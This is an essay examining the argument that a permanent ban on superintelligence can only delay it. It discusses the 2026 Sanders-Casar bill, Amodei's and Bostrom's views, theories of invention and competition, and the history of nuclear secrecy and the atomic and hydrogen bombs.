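# The technological inevitability objection to banning superintelligence forever

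## The argument that a permanent ban can only delay superintelligence

According to the technological inevitability objection, someone will eventually build any technology that is feasible and valuable, so a permanent ban on superintelligence could delay it but not prevent it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual work. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would impose such a ban. Critics of the objection reply that people have turned down useful technologies before, and that so few companies can do the leading work on AI that governments could still stop them.

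### Permanent bans and pauses

A permanent ban is a worldwide prohibition on building superintelligence with no end date and no condition for lifting it. A pause is a halt meant to end, either after a set time or once the world meets a stated condition. These terms do not determine how long either measure would last. A later government can repeal a permanent ban within a few years, and a pause can last beyond the lifetimes of everyone who agreed to it if the world never meets its condition.

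Under these definitions, the best-known call for a prohibition is a call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025.

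The signatories want different things after a prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, refers there to the science needed to advance safely toward superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the Statement as conditional and titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Someone who signs on those terms can accept that superintelligence will arrive one day, so the inevitability objection is a problem for them only if the prohibition would collapse before scientists and the public were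 satisfied.

Few people ask for a prohibition that never ends. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek agreements that stop anyone, anywhere, from developing superintelligence. The bill therefore aims for a worldwide permanent ban, although the law itself would bind only those within American reach. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered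 the bill unlikely to pass Congress. Even its supporters vary in their commitment to a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The bill also sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill's text goes further and outlaws systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the sponsors attribute that capacity to models already in use. President Trump uses the word even more loosely. Roll Call's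 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he plans to call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

A ban's threshold affects how hard the ban is to maintain. A low threshold covers systems that many developers can already build and that customers already pay for. If the threshold is high, regulators may find out only after a system has crossed it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, argued in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from current ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not.

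### The premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. It is valuable to whoever builds it.
3. Over time, many actors will become able to build it.
4. No restraint binds all of those actors for ever.
5. So someone eventually builds it, and a permanent ban can only delay that.

The case for feasibility starts from the human brain, which shows that matter can think. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) accepts this point, though it rejects the inevitability objection. Evolution produced nervous systems without planning ahead and with little ability to backtrack, and the known physical limits of computation leave room for machines that do the brain's work faster and more efficiently. Kaplan disagrees. He regards intelligence as a loose bundle of competencies with no common scale, and expects self-improving programs to level off, just as a browser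 can load a page ever faster but never before the user asks for it. Progress probably will level off, but the browser example gives no reason to think it will do so below the best human performance. It also has not levelled off yet. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

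The argument requires only that some actor able to build superintelligence expects to benefit from it, even if that expectation is wrong. Borretti argues that people would not receive the gains, because humans would lose control of the economy that such machines created. The motive to build superintelligence would disappear only if every potential builder came to believe this.

The premise about many actors describes a trend, but few actors have the necessary capability in 2026. Borretti counts two frontier companies, both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and only two countries in the race. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted and even North Korea built. His count of companies is too low, since he also lists DeepMind among the firms whose researchers move back and forth, and treats China as a contender. Still,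 capability is concentrated, and the objection depends on that changing as costs fall and methods spread.

Most of the dispute concerns the premise about restraint, which can mean two things. If "restraint" covers only outside constraints such as treaties, inspections and penalties, it is quite plausible that none of them will hold everywhere forever. But the conclusion then follows only if any actor free to build superintelligence will choose to. If "restraint" also covers an actor's own unwillingness, the argument no longer needs that assumption, but the premise then means that someone will eventually be able to build superintelligence and want to. This is almost the same as the conclusion, so it needs its own evidence.

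In political debate the objection usually appears in a narrower form. Responding to the Sanders-Casar announcement, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that if the United States stopped developing advanced AI, China would continue and gain a decisive lead while the risks remained (ITIF, 2026). This is an argument against the United States stopping alone. It does not show that a ban joined by China would fail, and the bill's sponsors say they want such a ban. Casar has acknowledged the complaint that a mandatory domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. The inevitability objection succeeds against a worldwide ban only if even an agreement between the leading powers would eventually break down, or a newcomer would escape it.

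### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the clearest recent statement of the objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", and gave five reasons, some stronger than others.

Amodei writes that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". His evidence is the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. This supports the claim that powerful AI is feasible, and it suggests that secrecy will only briefly limit how many actors can build it. But the method, though simple, requires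 computing power on a scale that is scarce.

Amodei also argues that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast. That is a strong reason to doubt that a single company achieves much by abstaining. It has little force against a ban, because a law binds all the companies in its territory at once, and Amodei himself proposes a common legal framework to manage the race between companies within democracies.

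Amodei expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI even if every company in the democratic world stopped, whether by mutual agreement or by government order. He attributes this to the technology's economic and military value, and puts the economic value at trillions of dollars a year. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. In his argument, AI's value is both the motive to build it and the reason agreements would not hold.

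The fifth and last consideration is enforcement. Amodei sees no meaningful mechanism for it, and so no way to persuade those states to stop. This consideration depends more than the other four on when it was made. As of January 2026, governments had built no system for verifying a halt and had scarcely tried. The lack of a mechanism shows that a ban could not have begun that month, but it is weak evidence about what governments could build in ten years if they wanted to.

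In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but one of those remedies is hard to reconcile with its passage on inevitability. Amodei wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and the equipment to make them, which he thinks would slow those countries down by a few years. If that works, the technology has a physical bottleneck that governments can control, and they could use it to enforce a ban. He could answer that a few years is much shorter than forever, and that denying chips to a rival is easier than giving them up oneself. Both answers are fair, but they make the dispute about how long a restraint can last, which calling the technology "inevitable" doesn't address.

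The passage is also about what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which differs slightly from superintelligence. He describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A government could in principle permit such a system and ban anything more capable. His argument extends to superintelligence if superintelligence is at least as tempting and, as he expects, each generation of AI helps to build the next. By September his position had shifted, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

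### Soon, eventually and now

People who call superintelligence inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- Someone will build it soon, whatever anyone does.
- Someone will build it at some time.
- It is therefore acceptable to build it now.

Amodei's passage moves between the claim about "soon" and the claim about "some time". His claim that slowing AI is untenable concerns the next few years, but his claim that the process became inevitable with the transistor sets no deadline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a general form of the second claim. The five-step argument above also establishes, at most, the second claim, because none of its premises mentions a date.

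Borretti separates the claims by attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". An event is "n-inevitable" if it will happen within n years regardless of what people do. Someone who holds that superintelligence is 10-inevitable must also hold that it is 100-inevitable, but the reverse does not follow. Without a number, "inevitable" sets no time limit, and over a long enough future almost anything qualifies, including human extinction. Borretti compares this to a person's own death, which is certain to come but is no reason to die today.

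The step from "eventually" to "now" ignores how long a ban could delay superintelligence. Let T be the number of years until someone builds superintelligence with no ban in place, and B the number under the strongest ban that governments could achieve. The ban then delays superintelligence by B − T years. If superintelligence will come eventually despite the ban, B is finite, and if it will come soon, B is also small. Suppose T is 10. The ban delays superintelligence by two years if B is 12 and by 190 years if B is 200, yet B is finite in both cases. A government therefore can't work out what it would lose by building now just from knowing that superintelligence will come eventually.

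The step can be repaired only with extra premises. A company or country may argue that B − T is close to zero and that it would build superintelligence more responsibly than whoever would otherwise build it first. Amodei's wish to keep democracies ahead rests on roughly this reasoning. The argument depends on the claim about "soon" and on a comparison between builders, which the inevitability of superintelligence does not support.

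Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, mainly because the industry is concentrated. Governments have obvious places to intervene in a technology that needs hundreds of billions of dollars and a small pool of experts. He adds that China and the United States can cooperate because both want to avoid a catastrophe. These are good reasons to think that a ban could work at first, but much weaker reasons to think that it could last forever. Borretti concedes that nobody now alive controls what the world looks like in a million years. Advocates of a permanent ban therefore still have to answer the undated claim that superintelligence will eventually be built.

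Belief in inevitability can also help to make itself true. Amodei makes a similar point about the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If a laboratory is sure its rivals will never stop, it has a reason to hurry, and its hurry convinces the rivals that it won't stop either. Where that happens, the fact that everyone is building is poor evidence that they would have built regardless of what they believed.

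### What would count as a counterexample

The objection can be tested against history if there are technologies that people have forgone. A case qualifies when the technology was feasible, someone stood to gain from it, and everyone who could have built or used it chose not to.

Each condition excludes a kind of example that can seem relevant but isn't. We learn nothing about restraint from machines that nobody knew how to make, or from devices that people dropped for something better, since by then nobody stood to gain from them. If most countries abstained while one went ahead in secret, the case is an example of how a ban fails. Under the condition about choice, a government that holds back because it fears sanctions still counts as showing restraint, because it has made the kind of choice any real ban would rely on. A government that could not obtain or pay for the materials does not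 count.

Even a case that passes cannot refute a claim with no date on it, because a technology that everyone has left alone for fifty years may still appear in the fifty-first. Such a case does show that the technology was not 50-inevitable, which is enough to contradict the claim about "soon". If the abstention still looks secure, with able actors who remain uninterested, the case also weakens the assumption that whoever is free to build a valuable thing will build it. Whether that carries over to superintelligence depends on how strong the temptation is by comparison, because people who can give up a modest advantage for generations may still be unable to give up a very large one.

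## Theories of why technologies get built

The inevitability objection depends on the claim that someone who is free to build a valuable technology will eventually do it, and scholars have proposed several reasons to think so. Some argue that the state of knowledge can put many people in a position to make the same invention. Others hold that technology develops by a logic of its own, or that societies that go without a technology lose out to competitors. Each theory would pose a different problem for a ban.

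### Multiple discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz each worked out the calculus, four observers discovered sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

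The list is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones. The list is weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable, because inventions that nobody ever made cannot appear on it. If, for every invention with two inventors, there were ten others equally ready to be invented that had none, the list would look the same. The list is also biased in the other direction. Once news of an invention spreads, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so the list misses people who would have got there a little later. Even when several people do reach the same result, decades can separate them. Gregor Mendel reported his results on heredity in 1865, and the three botanists who share the entry with him reached theirs in 1900.

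Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of this kind show only that independent discovery is possible. He reviews studies that tried to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. The figure was 2.9 percent for protein structures between 1999 and 2017, and about 0.02 percent for American patents.

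Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a chance p of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is (1 − p)^20. That is between 54 and 67 percent if p is 2 to 3 percent. But more researchers pursue ideas that look important from the start. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If p is 10 percent for an important idea, the chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the major ideas in human knowledge are fairly robust to the loss of any one discoverer, but the minor ones are not.

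Superintelligence is one of the ideas that look important from the start, which supports Amodei's point that one company's abstention changes little. But a ban would lower p, which depends on how many people are free to work on a problem and have the money and equipment to do so. Gray could have replaced Bell as the telephone's inventor because nobody had banned telephones. If a ban cut p from 10 percent to 1 percent a year, the chance of a 20-year gap would rise from 12 percent to 82 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and nobody knows how far a real ban would lower p.

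Most of Ogburn and Thomas's entries are also findings that a few people could reach with a telescope, a laboratory bench or a pencil, whereas frontier AI takes data centers. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that key insights about neural networks came well before computing was cheap enough for them to have much effect. He argued that once computing is cheap enough, any PhD student can experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to come much later. A ban would therefore become harder to enforce as computing became cheaper.

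### Determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic, or under pressures that human choice can do little to change. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, because each one needs the knowledge and manufacturing skill that earlier ones supply. A society has to master the steam-mill before the hydroelectric plant, and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence included cases where people independently invented the same thing at about the same time, and the rarity of inventions far ahead of their time. He also thought that machinery shapes society, for instance by requiring certain kinds of workers and certain ways of organizing their work.

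A fixed order limits how early a technology can arrive, but it doesn't guarantee that the technology will arrive. Running reactors requires electrical engineering, for example, yet plenty of countries with electricity have no reactors. Heilbroner himself thought determinism fitted one period of history better than others, when capitalism had freed technical change and the public institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On that account, technology looks unstoppable largely because nobody has built the means to stop it. Amodei described much the same situation in January 2026, when he saw no mechanism for enforcing a halt.

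The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the term *la technique* for the whole body of efficient methods in every field of life, including machines. In Dafoe's summary, Ellul held that people do make choices, but under pressure, and that they arrive at *la technique*. If Ellul was right, no government would keep up a ban for long, because people would always choose the efficient option in the end. But his theory is hard to test, because it offers no way to tell beforehand which efficient method people will settle on. A treaty with inspectors and a register of chips is also an efficient method if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe.

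Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined these ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Dafoe counts Winner among the scholars who treated technology as having a kind of autonomy, but also credits him with a looser picture, in which societies drift on a "sea of unintended consequences" as one invention follows another. Drift is weak support for inevitability, because people who drift into a technology might have avoided it if they had paid attention, which a campaign for a ban is one way to do.

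From the 1980s, the social constructivist school rejected determinism altogether. Its best-known case is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and took nerve to ride, but women and older men wanted a bicycle they were less likely to fall off. Makers offered many designs for years because groups of riders and potential riders disagreed about what was wrong with the existing ones. The air tire began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing crowds laughed at it until they saw how fast it was. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle became the standard design only after such disputes had died down.

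Pinch and Bijker make a good case that the form of a technology is not fixed in advance. An opponent of the inevitability objection needs to show more than that, because there would have been some kind of bicycle whichever group had prevailed. A ban on superintelligence concerns whether anyone builds it at all, and detailed histories of design offer little evidence on that question. They do suggest that AI could develop in other directions, and a society content with those might find it easier to do without superintelligence.

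Dafoe began his doctorate in a Cornell department where constructivism prevailed and his colleagues regarded determinism as a straw man. He noticed that scholars' conclusions tended to depend on their methods. Those who studied the decisions of particular inventors found human choice everywhere, while scholars looking at centuries of history found trends that nobody seemed to have chosen. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the second group to someone who sees that the tides follow the moon but can't explain why. It would be a mistake to dismiss the pattern, but it needs a mechanism, and Dafoe proposed one.

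### Selection by competition

In 2015 Dafoe set out his mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He accepts that a new technology forces nobody to use it, and that many groups may ignore it at first. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war, its rivals must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of this the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

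Competition can shape leaders' choices without an actual defeat, because leaders try to foresee what they will need to compete, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing planes. Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Britain long kept small local power systems, which Hughes thought suited its ideas about democracy. Under the pressure of war, once the cost of these systems had become excessive, Britain replaced them with a national grid. Dafoe's main case is Tokugawa Japan, which lived largely without guns until Western warships arrived.

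This theory supports the inevitability objection better than determinism does, because it explains how a technology can spread even when people don't want it to. But it depends on conditions that a ban could change.

The mechanism requires a first adopter for other states to fear, and there is none while every state complies with a worldwide ban. A single defector could start it, which is a good reason to worry about defectors, but the theory doesn't establish that any state will defect. That depends on what each state expects the others to do, which game theorists study with models of races.

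The technology must also strengthen whoever adopts it. A state whose superintelligence escaped its control would have gained nothing. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental limits above military and economic competition because a civilization can outcompete its neighbors and still be unable to sustain itself where it lives. A civilization that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would fail in a similar way. But selection works through results. When a society ruined itself in the past, others survived and could learn from its example, whereas a disaster that reached everyone would leave nobody to learn. Before any disaster, leaders would act on their expectations, and they might well expect to stay in control.

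The intensity of competition also matters, because societies under weak pressure can hold on for a long time to preferences that put them at a disadvantage. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world has much more of a common culture than it had a hundred years ago. But he adds that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics in almost every country, and the American debate about China and AI supports his point.

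Governments can also make breaking a ban a competitive disadvantage. If the major powers answered any attempt to build superintelligence with an embargo or an attack on the data centers, the attempt would weaken the state that made it, and selection would favor states that abstained. The major powers would have to notice the attempt before it produced a system that could defeat them, and superintelligence might leave them less time to do so than a technology that pays off slowly.

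### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) begins with the expectation that if technology keeps developing on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain most of the important capabilities it can provide. His bolder Technological Completion Conjecture, which does not rely on rivalry, holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

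The conjecture does not specify when a technology will be developed. Bostrom accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen in another place and century, or might be replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. He thinks such differences affect when people obtain a capability, not whether they do. Even if funders neglect a line of research for a long time, he thinks people will eventually reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

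He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with an indefinitely long effort. Or an important capability might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A successful permanent ban on superintelligence would probably be a counterexample of the second kind.

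A ban on superintelligence would not make the conjecture's "if" clause false, because the clause is about scientific and technological effort as a whole. A world without superintelligence would still have physicists, neuroscientists and chip designers, and probably AI developers working below the legal threshold. Their efforts would continue, so the condition would hold, and the conjecture implies that someone would obtain the forbidden capability anyway.

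That prediction depends mainly on the argument about the tiny effort. The argument poses a serious problem for a ban that forbids only the last step. Chips would keep improving, brain science would advance and permitted AI systems would help with the research, until a small group could do in secret what used to take an industry. But Bostrom is describing capabilities that people neglect, and neglect is much milder than prohibition. Neglected research may lack funding, but no inspectors are looking for it. Under a ban, the tiny effort would have to stay hidden until it succeeded.

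Governments could slow the erosion by widening the ban to cover advanced chips and the research that leads toward superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill already partly does this with its list of precursor traits. But each extension covers more work that people have good reasons to want, and a ban that kept widening would eventually stop technological development in general, the one situation the "if" clause excludes. Advocates of a permanent ban therefore have to choose a boundary somewhere in between and defend it indefinitely, perhaps with the kind of single world authority Bostrom has discussed elsewhere.

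Bostrom also remarks that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture could therefore be true even if people learned how to build superintelligence and never built it. That leaves room for a ban, though less than for many weapons. A state can build a missile and leave it in a silo, but developers would have to train and test a superintelligence to be sure they had one, and by then the ban would have failed. They would have to stop after learning how to build the system but before building it.

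Obtaining a capability may also not require building a particular machine that provides it. If people could develop the cures and inventions they hope for from superintelligence by slower means, they might obtain all of those capabilities without it. Never building superintelligence would then contradict the conjecture only if superintelligence also offered something important that nothing else could, such as its speed of thought.

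### Inevitability as a belief

Critics often ask why people who raise the objection are so confident. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace that confidence to views about history. They study the dispute over whether human-level AI will transform society. Whether governments could ban superintelligence is a different question, but it involves the same forecasts. They find that the dispute rests on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. In their view, none of the available answers can be scientifically proven.

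Their example is a long quarrel between two forecasters. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, sees a single exponential trend running from the Big Bang to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, prefers S-shaped curves, on which growth eventually levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Both men forecast by extending a curve, and the data don't determine which curve to use. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, relied less on curves in a 1993 paper for NASA. He also wrote that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because they stood to gain so much. This claim about human motives is close to Dafoe's mechanism.

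Fisher and Severini are right that a trend line cannot make a prediction certain. But they also distinguish a "strong" view, that the transformation is inevitable, from a "weak" view, that it is likely, and their criticism is much more effective against the strong view. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 also counts against the skeptics who expected progress to stall early. A government considering a ban would have reason to worry about a defector even if superintelligence were only probable.

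In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a more political argument about what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us". For decades, he writes, forecasters have put human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is close enough to justify huge investment but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for the forecast. In his account, investors fund the work because the goal seems close, and researchers follow the money. Governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies, and other approaches to AI go unfunded.

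Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, likewise notes that companies that make their money from AI obviously benefit when it seems inevitable. To show that people can change course, he points to American school districts that banned phones after evidence that they harmed teenagers' mental health. This is weak evidence that a ban on developing a technology can work, because the schools restricted only where children could use phones, and manufacturers kept making them. Eisikovits also concedes that the national security argument is compelling, but objects that it favors arms races over arms control.

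Some critics worry more about what belief in determinism does to democracy. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars widely recognize determinism's antidemocratic slant, and considers how citizens come to regard some technologies as obligatory. If people think a technology is coming whatever they do, they have little reason to debate or vote on it. Dafoe answers such criticism by arguing that a naive model of what people can change hinders those who want to shape history. They do better to find out where the pressure against them is strong and work elsewhere. This advice is sensible if they have measured the pressure rather than relied on a company's claims about it.

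A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits when others believe it. A chipmaker gains when people believe that demand for chips will grow, and demand may still grow. The chipmaker's interest is a good reason to give less weight to its unsupported claims and to ask why one forecast gets so much publicity. But it is irrelevant to arguments whose steps other people can check, such as those from multiple discovery and from competition. Not everyone who makes these arguments profits from AI, either. Bostrom published his conjecture before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

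The charge that the forecast is self-fulfilling is different because it does bear on whether superintelligence is inevitable. Fisher and Severini write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. But the race is real even if it starts from a mistaken belief. A company that stops believing in inevitability has the same competitors as before, and they may still believe in it. A ban would have to change what all the serious builders expect of one another at roughly the same time.

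## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Nuclear weapons are the best historical evidence for the inevitability objection. Physicists tried to keep the key results secret and failed. The United States built an atomic bomb within seven years of the discovery of fission, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. When American advisers then recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, President Truman overruled them, and both countries soon had it. The timing of the bombs and the number of countries that built them give the objection less support.

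### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and feared that they would lead to bombs. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret.

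By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, which they estimated at about two per split. German troops had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Only cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

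Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding if someone else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. A mistaken news release had also led them to think an American team had already announced the Paris team's main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted official research programs in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

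One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, much as proponents of the objection would expect. But when Joliot refused, he was more interested in nuclear power than in a bomb, which he thought was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The plan was a private request from people who could neither reward cooperation nor punish refusal, so its failure is weak evidence about what governments could enforce.

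A later attempt at secrecy did better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was keeping all sensitive American work out of print, with no help from the government. German scientists rejected carbon because of their own faulty measurements, and spent the war short of the rare form of hydrogen they tried to use instead. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

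According to a review in The New York Review of Books of a history of the Soviet bomb, the silence also alerted a Soviet physicist, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Breit's committee was also withholding results only from Germany, and the American government used them to build a bomb. This kind of secrecy can change who builds a weapon first, and when, but the people keeping the secret may intend to build the weapon themselves.

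### The American and Soviet atomic bombs

Several countries studied the bomb during the Second World War. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, counts three that decided to build one: Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain set its work aside in 1943 and joined the American effort, the Manhattan Project, as a junior partner. The Soviet effort stayed small until August 1945. Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt, and Japan's research made little progress. Only the United States finished a bomb during the war, spending about $2 billion at the time and employing more than 100,000 people. Germany surrendered before the first bomb was ready.

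Britain and the United States started work on the bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany never built it. If they had known this would happen, they would have had much less reason to spend so heavily on an unproven weapon during a war. Soviet leaders knew about the Manhattan Project from their spies but felt no urgency. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by Holloway, the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Stalin ordered a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima.

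The date of the first bomb therefore depended on one government's decision, which was based on a mistake, and the date of the second depended on the first. In a peaceful 1940s the bomb might have arrived years later, but it is much harder to argue that it would never have arrived. The basic discoveries were in print by the spring of 1939, physicists in at least five countries understood what they might lead to, and reactors built for electricity would have produced plutonium, one of the two materials that can be used to make a bomb.

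The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the design the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American bomb and key information about how to detonate it. Perfect American security would have delayed the Soviet bomb but not prevented it. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, roughly two to three years later than it did. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites the book behind that report for a difference of a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Soviet physicists could use the stolen information because their own research was already well advanced by 1941.

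In 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries began negotiating through the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control, but the talks failed. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have accepted control even if the Americans had told him about the bomb before using it. He argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious remedy. A country that already has a weapon will struggle to persuade a rival to do without it. In 1949 nobody had a hydrogen bomb, so the two sides could have agreed on more equal terms not to build one.

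### The hydrogen bomb debate

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei fuse and release far more energy. American scientists had worked on the idea since the war without finding a workable design. After the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged an intensive effort to build the bomb, which officials then called "the super". The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue it. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

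The General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October, thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. Because the fuel was cheap and builders could always add more, they saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority program, and all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon altogether.

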